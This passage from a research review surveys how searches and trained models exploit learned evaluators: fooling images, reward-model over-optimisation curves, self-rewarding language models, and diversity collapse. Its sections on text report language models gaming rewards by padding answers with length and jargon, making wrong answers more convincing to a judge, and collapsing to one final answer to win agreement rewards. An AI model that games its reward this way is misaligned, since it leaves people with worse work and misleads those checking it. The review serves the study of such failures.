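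Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories. The region it assigns to a category can be far larger than the region containing that category's training photographs, and the network can be most confident far from the boundary, where there are no training photographs. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur at all could lower its confidence on such images, but in 2014 no such model worked well on pictures as varied as ImageNet's.

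Some of the errors were specific to one network, and others were shared. The researchers tested images evolved against one network on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same top label to 64 percent of the ImageNet images and 46 percent of the digits. When the labels matched, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident. Two ImageNet networks with different designs gave matching labels for only about a fifth of the images. A second network can therefore expose many gamed images, but its agreement is weak evidence that an image is genuine.

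### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to address this by adding the fooling images to the training data with a separate label. The results differed between the two networks.

For a digit classifier, the researchers added an eleventh category containing 6,000 fooling images, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. They then added 1,000 of the new images to the training set and repeated the process. Each network learned to reject the earlier fooling images. But even after 15 networks, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, evolution could still find unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

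For ImageNet, the researchers added 9,000 fooling images as category 1,001, about seven times as many as in a typical category. After one round of retraining, the median confidence that evolved images could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, because the digits are also simple shapes.

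The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable images that people had bred on Picbreeder in the fooling category. It had partly learned to reject the look of CPPN images in general, including good ones. This helps it classify photographs but makes it a poor evaluator for a system that draws with CPPNs.

### A large preference model in place of the human

Fooling images show that a search can defeat a classifier, but not how true quality changes as the search proceeds. Measuring that with people would take a huge number of judgements, because the effects are small and must be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a preference model with 6 billion parameters.

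The researchers used the large model to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs of text answers, then trained smaller preference models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model. Since the search never optimised the large model's score, that score could serve as the true reward.

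The proxy's score kept climbing, while the true reward rose and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones, using the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n, this distance d is

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

which is about 2.4 for 1,000 candidates and 3.2 for 60,000. The true reward R followed

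$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β is how quickly further optimisation uses up the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results up to 60,000, which is a good test.

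The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. If a better evaluator halves β, the peak reward doubles to 2.5 and the best number of candidates rises to about 200 billion. A moderate improvement in an evaluator can therefore move the start of the decline from a routine budget to one too large to be practical.

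Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n, and β changed smoothly enough with size to be predictable. More training data also gave higher true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger proxies learned almost nothing. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out data held up equally well, whether that error was due to their size or the amount of training data. Held-out accuracy was therefore somewhat informative here, at least for comparing evaluators of the same kind.

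A larger language model producing the answers gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but it did not over-optimise more. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this result is weaker than the one for proxy size.

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length even well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible view mathematically. The preference models they measured looked light-tailed, so they suspect the decline arises because error and true value are not independent.

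The large model is only a stand-in for a person, and its ratings can differ from what people want. The experiment cannot detect errors that the large model shares with the proxies, so the results probably miss part of the gap between a learned score and human judgement.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because the theorem allows a steady rise, their name for it, "inevitability of reward hacking", is too strong. The same is true of a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which describes the initial rise and later decline as inevitable for these methods.

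*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a simple example to show that an inaccurate evaluator can still be safe to select on. If an evaluator overrates every candidate by the same amount, all its scores are wrong but its ranking is perfect, so selecting on it does no damage. Errors do damage when they favour the wrong candidates near the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that the true value of the winner can decline as the number of candidates grows only if, somewhere near the top, candidates with higher scores are worse on average.

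They then looked for such declines in real data. Their largest collection had 32 answers to each question. It covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with 65 combinations of task and learned evaluator. Declines were rare and occurred only in programming.

A separate experiment used 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When the evaluators could see both the question and the answer, none of the four clearly became less accurate as the number of answers grew. When the researchers hid the questions, one evaluator was most accurate when choosing among 4 answers and 6 percentage points less accurate with 256. This drop disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question would have been, so it seems to have come partly from an unfamiliar input format. These results suggest that evaluators can stay accurate when choosing from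 small pools of ordinary answers, but they are weak evidence about evolution, which would go on to breed new answers from the winners.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a clean formula. A preference model with 70 billion parameters played the human, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true reward can be no more than about

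$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them that is relevant to the task. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If K is already larger than ln(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

Because of the square root and the logarithm, adding data increases the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent. In the experiments, the best true reward that each proxy could reach followed this kind of curve closely, even after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The proof treats a response that appears in no comparison as unknown, whereas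 a real network can generalise to it.

### Images, molecules and prose

Image generators can be trained against a learned reward, commonly an aesthetic score that a network learns from people's ratings of pictures. *CriticHack* (2026) notes that over-optimisation in diffusion models appears as a decline on a held-out measure while the learned score keeps rising. Its own experiments, on robots rewarded by a model that watches them, show a failure that a held-out measure would miss. The robots completed their task more often, but one specific kind of mistake also became more common. Similarly, the average quality of generated pictures could improve while every portrait acquired the same flaw.

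In chemistry, researchers can train a model on measured compounds to predict a property, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and search for new molecules with high predictions. The arithmetic of the best of 1,000 applies here too. If half the variation in predictions is error, the top molecules should turn out about half as far above average as predicted, and those least like the measured compounds may fall further short. But the predictor is only a surrogate for measurement, and chemists can make the most promising molecules and measure them.

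Recent experiments with text are closer to creative work, although most involve factual answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions, with a checklist of criteria as the reward. On a separate set of questions, the true score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600. The checklist score kept rising, to 72 percent. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. Breaking a judgement into narrower criteria therefore did not prevent over-optimisation.

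*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning, and the decline came much sooner. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent while the reward rose. By the end, the answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, 141 had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

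Other text that exploits an evaluator's flaws has similar features. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare words that trigger quirks in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an evaluator that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

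*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case closer to evolutionary search, a report by Wahi on mutating the instructions given to a language model. One mutation raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. For stories, the best evidence is still the small sample from Bradley and colleagues' search, in which readers' ratings stopped rising once the language model's score was above 0.995. A story that scores well by exploiting flaws in its evaluator may be harder to spot than a bad legal answer, since there is no answer key to check it against.

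### When gaming comes early, late or not at all

Searches exploited the evaluator's errors early when they could produce almost anything and the evaluator had been trained on few examples of bad work. Cully and Demiris provide an unusually direct comparison between a freer search and a more restricted one. Their robot arm drew digits, and the fitness score measured how accurately an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits could rebuild each drawing. In one version, evolution controlled the arm's joints directly. In the other, it could only combine lines and arcs that the arm had already learned to draw.

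The version with direct control scored higher, both on average and for its best drawings, but apart from the 0s and 1s, its drawings were mostly scribbles. The restricted version drew recognisable digits despite its lower scores. The researchers judged the drawings by eye, but the contrast was consistent across ten runs. They think direct control let the search produce exactly the angles and crossings the network responded to, whereas restricting it to lines and arcs ruled out most scribbles. A search that edits whole sentences is similarly protected against gibberish, but not against flattery or padding.

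Gaming began later, or did not occur within the budget tested, when the evaluator was larger, had more data or only had to choose from a modest pool of candidates. It may never occur if the evaluator's errors don't change the ranking, or if they are independent of quality and light-tailed. A clean test result cannot establish either condition. Gui and colleagues show that a search with N candidates is affected mainly by the top 1/N of the ranking, so a fault confined to a smaller fraction has almost no effect until the search grows.

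Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one kind of picture that makes up 1 in 100,000 candidates. A test on 1,000 pictures has about a 1 percent chance of including one. The runs that evolved three-dimensional objects for an image classifier each made 2.5 million evaluations, and a search of that size would find about 25 such pictures even by sampling at random. An evolutionary search would also keep them and breed from them because of their high scores.

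## Does an evaluator that keeps learning stay tied to human judgement?

A fixed evaluator often misjudges what a search finds because the candidates are unlike anything in its training data. Continuing to train it on those candidates is an obvious remedy, but this can also change its standard. The evaluator may learn a new standard from the search's own output, or become less accurate because nothing in the system rewards accuracy. Even an evaluator that doesn't change can stop matching human judgement if the people it imitates change their minds.

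### Critics that learn only from the search

Todd and Werner warned that their critics, cut off from human influence, could develop an aesthetic of their own. If most critics happened to favour tunes that leap from the lowest note to the highest, composers of such tunes would have more children, even if human listeners found the tunes unpleasant.

Machado and colleagues kept a fixed set of paintings in the training data to prevent this. They expect the contest between evolution and classifier to end either when evolution stops finding images that the classifier accepts, or when the classifier can no longer separate evolved images from paintings. The second outcome could mean that the images have come to resemble paintings, or only that the classifier's measurements miss the differences. The classifier's error rate would be the same in both cases, so a person has to look at the images to tell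 which has happened.

### Going in circles and losing the signal

Coevolution can also fail by cycling. Suppose a search can draw stripes, spirals and dots, and the critic trains only on the latest round. After a round of stripes the critic rejects stripes, so the search moves to spirals and then to dots. By then the critic's training data no longer contains stripes, so it accepts them again. The search gets its images past the critic in every round without improving. Soderlund and Blair saw this kind of forgetting in critics retrained on only the latest ten images. Training on every past round does not help if the contest is circular, as in rock, paper, scissors.

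In another common failure, one side gets so far ahead that every candidate receives the same score, which leaves no basis for selection. *QUEST* (2026) describes this in training a language model to write research reports. At first, a judge model scored each report against a checklist, but about half the scores were close to the maximum, so good and poor reports were hard to tell apart. The researchers then had the judge compare each report with one by a teacher model, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model in training was still weaker than its teacher, so nearly every report lost and the scores became useless for training.

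If each report loses 99 percent of the time, a batch of eight contains a win or a tie only about 8 percent of the time. In the other batches, all eight reports score zero. The judge in *QUEST* did not learn, but a critic that improves much faster than the search would cause the same problem.

### Language models that grade their own training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single language model as both writer and judge, so that training changed both at once. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round worked as follows:

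1. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new requests.
2. It grades each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the program averages the grades.
3. The best and worst answers to each request form a pair, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one.
4. The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

| Measure | Human examples only | One self-graded round | Two self-graded rounds |
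|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answer (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Agreement with people rose by three points without any new human data, so an evaluator that trains on its own verdicts does not necessarily drift from human judgement right away. The human grading examples had helped far more, raising agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The test used answers people had written, so it could not show whether the judge was still reliable on the much longer answers the model now wrote. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and also preferred the later models. They note that length may explain part of the gain.

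*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a model to judge answers as well as write them. The model graded the same answer several times, compared pairs of those gradings, and learned to produce gradings like the ones it had picked as better. Over four rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Without the extra judge training, it reached 35.5 percent.

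The judge did less well. After one round, when the model compared two gradings, it chose the one with the higher score 98 percent of the time, up from 63 percent. When the scores were equal, it chose the one it saw first 88 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its agreement with human rankings improved only temporarily. Its agreement with GPT-4 on the answers it had picked as best and worst, ignoring ties, rose from 74 percent before the first round to 79 percent after the fourth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of this kind of divergence, in which model judges become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

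Other attempts stopped improving sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that win rates fell in the third round, both for its own method and for a model that graded its own answers. It reused the same requests in every round, which may have contributed to the decline.

### When agreement becomes the reward

Later researchers often worked on mathematics, where they could compare the model's verdicts with known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each problem 32 times and rewarded each attempt that matched the most common answer. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third, accuracy on test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model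 had started to give almost the same final answer to every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that worked out the right answers to two unrelated science questions, then wrote "0" as its final answer to both. It received full reward because its other attempts also ended in "0". Always giving the same answer is the surest way to maximise this reward, so the collapse to a single answer does not depend on any flaw in the judge.

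*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also describes a late collapse in accuracy while the reward kept rising, here when a model answered questions about the quality of its own solutions. Supplying the true answers for 1 percent of the problems prevented the collapse. For stories, the equivalent would be a small, steady supply of human judgements, though these are noisier than answers to mathematics problems.

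Self-training can also exaggerate a reasonable preference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a model would write a sad ending 60 percent of the time and a happy one 40 percent, and each round of training squares the odds between them. Over three rounds, the share of sad endings rises to 69, 84 and 96 percent. This sharpening helps with a factual question if the likelier answer is correct, but with endings it turns a mild preference into a near-certainty without any change in people's taste.

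*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about when training without outside labels works. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) leaves open whether training a judge on its own verdicts removes the circularity or only moves it.

### Has the judge changed, or the work?

If average scores rise during training, either the judge now gives higher scores to the same work or the work has changed. Researchers can tell which by having both the old and new judges score the old work, and by having the old judge score the new work.

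In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, judges from different rounds graded answers by the same original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, and this rise came from a change in the judge. Scores clustered near the maximum leave less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) makes the second comparison with a small model that graded its own answers to school mathematics problems. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge approved 94 percent of the answers, up from 72 percent, but only about 20 percent were correct. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after the first round, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Freezing the judge would not have prevented this,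 because it is gaming rather than drift. The gap between approval and accuracy was small or absent when the model already answered most questions correctly.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tests a method for telling the two apart while a system is running. To create cases with a known cause, the researchers deliberately changed the judge, either by substituting a smaller model or by telling it to choose the lower score when it was undecided between two.

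A language model's taste in creative writing can stay the same while its own writing changes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed OLMo-2 through four stages of training. The model's writing became more predictable, but the researchers detected no matching increase in how much it favoured predictable writing when judging. None of these stages trained the model on its own verdicts, so this was a milder test than self-rewarding.

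Regular updates can also keep an evaluator useful for longer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for creative writing and clinical counselling. With a fixed preference model as the only reward, results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In their method, a language model regularly reads the latest outputs and writes penalties for habits that the preference model seems to overrate. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The updates respond to the evaluator's suspected mistakes, whereas self-rewarding trains on outputs the evaluator rates highly. But a language model decides what counts as a mistake, so any bias it shares with the preference model would go uncorrected.

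The reference used to check an evaluator can also be unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) checked its creative-writing evaluators against a larger model trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories. Both came from the same model family, and the evaluators learned from labels based on the same votes. The paper raises the hypothesis that, on unfamiliar stories, such judges fall back on the preferences of the original models they were built from. If so, an evaluator and its reference could agree because of preferences they inherited from related models rather than learned from readers.

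### Good instincts can hide a bad evaluator

An evaluator can decay even if it never trains on its own output. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents living in a grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation and did not change during the agent's life. The action network chose the agent's movements and learned from those ratings. The agent became more likely to repeat a movement in similar circumstances if the rating rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell.

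Agents that ate enough and avoided danger survived and reproduced, with no separate fitness function. They passed on mutated copies of the genes for both networks, but nothing they had learned. Populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that did only one.

Early in a successful run, selection preserved the genes that made agents rate food highly, because newborns had to learn to approach it. Later generations approached food from birth, so a mutation that damaged the evaluation network did little harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because good inherited behaviour protects a poor evaluator from selection.

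The size of the effect depends on how often the evaluator matters. Suppose a faulty evaluator costs an agent a fraction s of its offspring, and mutation breaks a working evaluator in a fraction u of births. If repairs are too rare to count, the share of faulty evaluators settles at about

$$\frac{u}{s}$$

If mutation breaks evaluators at a rate u of 0.001 and selection against faulty ones has a strength s of 0.1, about 1 percent of evaluators are faulty. If inborn behaviour handles 99 out of 100 situations, s falls to 0.001 and the ratio u/s rises to 1. Selection can then no longer remove faulty evaluators as fast as mutation produces them, and working evaluators eventually disappear.

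Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond their original limit of a million time steps. It thrived for a long time but eventually died out. It is unclear from a single extinction how much the decay of the evaluators contributed. The general danger is that decay in a shielded evaluator goes unnoticed until conditions change and agents have to learn again, when they learn the wrong behavior from it.

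In creative search, a good generator can likewise protect the output from the effects of a poor evaluator. GenJam's later version played competent jazz without any explicit fitness function. A language model that already writes decent stories will keep doing so for a while under a poor evaluator. The quality of the stories is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator works, especially if the search is meant to move on to unfamiliar kinds of story.

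### When people change their minds

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers set up automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and other entities mentioned in tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade its answers, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

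Some developers added criteria when they came across a new type of bad answer, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of the second group at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. One developer twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

Changes like these put contradictory labels into an evaluator's training data. Suppose someone grades 100 stories and halfway through reverses a view that decides the verdict on 30 percent of them. About 15 of the first 50 grades now conflict with the new view. A model that matched the grader's final taste would agree with only about 85 of the 100 grades.

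More grading might not settle the criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that people's criteria depend on the outputs they have seen, so a new model with new faults can change them again. But the developers in their study had at most 40 minutes with the tool, which is too short to show how taste changes over months or years. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria as they read outputs. It raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs.

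Even when people can state their new criterion, a model judge may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 medical conversations, each with a model's reply to be graded, and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so in only 16.8 percent of cases when the language model Gemma was the judge and 32.2 percent when LLaMA was. Another language model rewrote the criteria, so some reversals may have been imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall.

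### Telling a new standard from a lost one

Some drift is welcome because artistic standards change. In 1874 a critic mocked Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* as less finished than wallpaper. An evaluator trained on such reviews and never updated would have steered a search away from a style that museums now prize. But people came to value Impressionist paintings after looking at them, whereas a self-trained evaluator can change its standard without anyone looking at the work.

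A blind comparison can test whether people agree with a change in the evaluator's standard. Researchers would take the works on which the old and new evaluators disagree most and ask people which they prefer, without saying which evaluator favoured each one. If people agree with the new evaluator 70 percent of the time, the change has support. If they agree only 30 percent of the time, the new evaluator probably no longer matches human judgement. A result near 50 percent could mean that the change is trivial or that people are divided.

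When people's tastes change, an evaluator should follow after it receives new human judgements. If its standard changes without new human data, the change has another cause and needs checking.

The difficult case is work that people dislike now but would value later. Viewers in a blind comparison in 1874 might well have rejected Monet's paintings. Researchers could give people time to get used to the new work, but people tend to like things more simply because they have seen them often. A fairer test would show one group the new evaluator's choices regularly for a few months and another group the old one's, then ask both groups to judge both sets. If each group prefers the set it knows, familiarity probably explains the preference. If both prefer the new set, researchers have good reason to accept the new standard.

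## Does a learned evaluator narrow what the search produces?

Suppose a search fills its archive with nothing but pleasant landscapes. The collection is more uniform than anyone wants, even though the evaluator scored each picture correctly. This is not gaming, because people would rate each picture well too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same failure in language models and points out that scoring outputs individually cannot reveal it, because each output is good on the measured qualities. A second evaluator that also scores one picture at a time would miss it too.

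### How averaging removes everyone's favourite

Half of an audience loves abstract pictures and the other half loves portraits. They rate three pictures out of 10:

| Picture | Abstract lovers | Portrait lovers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Portrait | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Landscape | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A search that selects pictures by their average rating keeps the landscape, which is nobody's favourite. That may be a fair compromise if the search can show only one picture. But an archive has room for both an abstract and a portrait, so every viewer would have a picture they rate 9.

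The result depends on how the evaluator was trained. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a model fitted to ratings learns the average, as in the table. A Bradley–Terry preference model trained on every pair equally often instead ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each item by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. With two equal groups, the three pictures tie. If abstract lovers make up 55 percent of the audience, the abstract scores 55, the landscape 50 and the portrait 45, so the search moves toward the larger group's favorite, even though the other group likes it least.

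Comparisons can also favour a compromise over a majority's first choice. Suppose 60 percent of people rank the abstract first, the landscape second and the portrait last, while 40 percent rank the landscape first and the abstract last. The abstract is preferred by 60 percent against each rival, so its average is 60. The landscape is preferred by 40 percent against the abstract and by everyone against the portrait, so it averages 70 and wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that preference training inherits from the Borda count.

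Optimisation then exaggerates whatever lead the winner has. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If that model wrote two kinds of story equally often, and a share p of people prefer the first kind, the ideal trained model writes them in the ratio

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so a 60 percent preference becomes 98 percent of the output. Only β = 1 would reproduce the audience's split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a trained model that may use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even though people like them about equally. An evolutionary search that keeps only the top scorer lacks the penalty that β controls, so a 51 percent majority can be enough for one option to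 take over the output entirely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of scores instead of one number. For the abstract in the table, the scores would cluster at 1 and 9, and a search could keep the abstract because some people love it.

### Picture evaluators with one taste

HPSv3, a preference model for pictures, was trained only on pairs where confidence that annotators agreed was over 95 percent. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that this discards the cases where unconventional tastes would appear. HPSv3 scores Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI-generated pictures often get 10 to 15.

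Low scores for paintings might only mean that most people prefer polished pictures, so Guo and colleagues also tested requests for unconventional work. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities such as harsh lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made pictures from both versions, and each evaluator had to pick the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption. A large language model, which agreed closely with human raters, supplied the correct answers.

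| Evaluator | Picked the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (matches pictures to text, no preference training) | 96.5% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, original version | 83.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The size of the bias depends on the model. BLIP-L's result shows that the requests were not too difficult to understand, and within the HPS family the newer versions did worse. Guo and colleagues accept that these evaluators find pictures most people consider attractive, as their makers intended, but they object to that aim.

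Of the tested versions of the image generator Flux, Flux Krea followed unconventional requests best. The company Krea had tuned this version to its team's taste, but starting from a less heavily tuned model may also have helped. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's view that tuning on "global" user preference suits goals with a right answer, such as correct anatomy, but works against a model's aesthetics.

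### Vision-language models in place of Picbreeder's users

Picbreeder's users had thousands of different tastes and didn't have to agree with one another. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and kept the rest of the system as close to the original as they could.

In each session, a model saw 100 images from the shared archive and either chose one to branch from or started from random images. It then picked parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one result with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5, and the ratings affected which images later sessions saw. The researchers fixed the session length because models that could choose when to stop tended to publish one minor variation after another. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every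 setting with six random seeds. The default model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the current step and the one before it.

To measure variety, the researchers turned every image into an embedding and chose 100 images that were as far apart as possible. Coverage is the largest distance from any image in the archive to the nearest of those 100, so an archive of near-copies has low coverage. Visual coverage uses embeddings of the images themselves, and semantic coverage uses embeddings of one-sentence captions. A third measure, recall, reflects how well the archive's best matches depict 1,824 common things.

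| Who chose the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Model, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Model, a quarter of steps random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Model, no memory | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| Model, memory of 10 steps | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
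| Model, full memory and a request for novelty | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.083 |
| Model, 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

With default settings, the model came close to people on recall but was no better than random choice on either kind of coverage. It could steer evolution towards recognisable things, but its archives held dozens of slight variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Its lines of descent also took smaller steps than those on the human site. For example, one car evolved by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

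The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, which was instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, while Picbreeder's users could evolve anything they liked.

### What made the archives more varied

Replacing a quarter of the model's choices with random ones raised both kinds of coverage without hurting recall. More randomness made the images harder to recognise. Even with random choices mixed in, the model kept selecting the same images to branch from, so images that looked different were often closely related by descent.

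More memory did not always make the archives more varied. With no memory, the model published duplicates, and visual coverage fell well below that of random choice. Remembering one step largely fixed this, but remembering ten made the archives less varied again, and several runs filled up with near-photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a model sticks more closely to its own reasons when it can reread them. Full memory restored much of the variety, but in those runs the model was also instructed to explain how each published image differed from the archive, which may have caused the improvement.

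The largest gain came from giving each session a personality. A language model wrote 1,000 of them, including a bored teenager trying to break the system and a collector of shiny pebbles. With only ten, each personality kept making similar images. One that was looking for the colour of terracotta produced many nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a personality seldom found its own earlier work among the 100 images it could choose from, so it usually had to start from an image made under a different personality.

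With 1,000 personalities, the archive's semantic coverage was 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730, but the standard error was 0.013, so the difference could easily be chance. A more serious problem is that 10 to 20 percent of the images in the many-personality archives were uninterpretable, noise-like patterns, which hardly appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that make a model respond to something people cannot see.

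These patterns matter because the measure of variety was itself a learned evaluator. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions. If it described one patch of static as feathers and another as a distant galaxy, the two would count towards semantic coverage as very different ideas, even though a person would see only static. In an archive of 2,000, 200 to 400 images would be noise-like, enough to affect a measure built on 100 widely spaced examples. The search never selected for coverage, so it was not gaming the measure in the usual sense, but this possible miscounting makes the apparent tie with people hard to trust. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same image several times to see whether the descriptions agree, and having people judge the archives.

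How the search narrows depends on the model. In shorter runs of 500 sessions, more capable models did not always choose better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older 2.5 Pro and kept choosing mushrooms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended towards psychedelic patterns, and two Qwen models produced almost nothing but noise.

### Sameness in writing and ideas

Language models now both write and judge the candidates in many creative searches, so any similarity among their outputs narrows the range such a search starts from. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity using 100 open-ended requests that people had put to chatbots, with 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models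 were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all pairs in the original data. So a real effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

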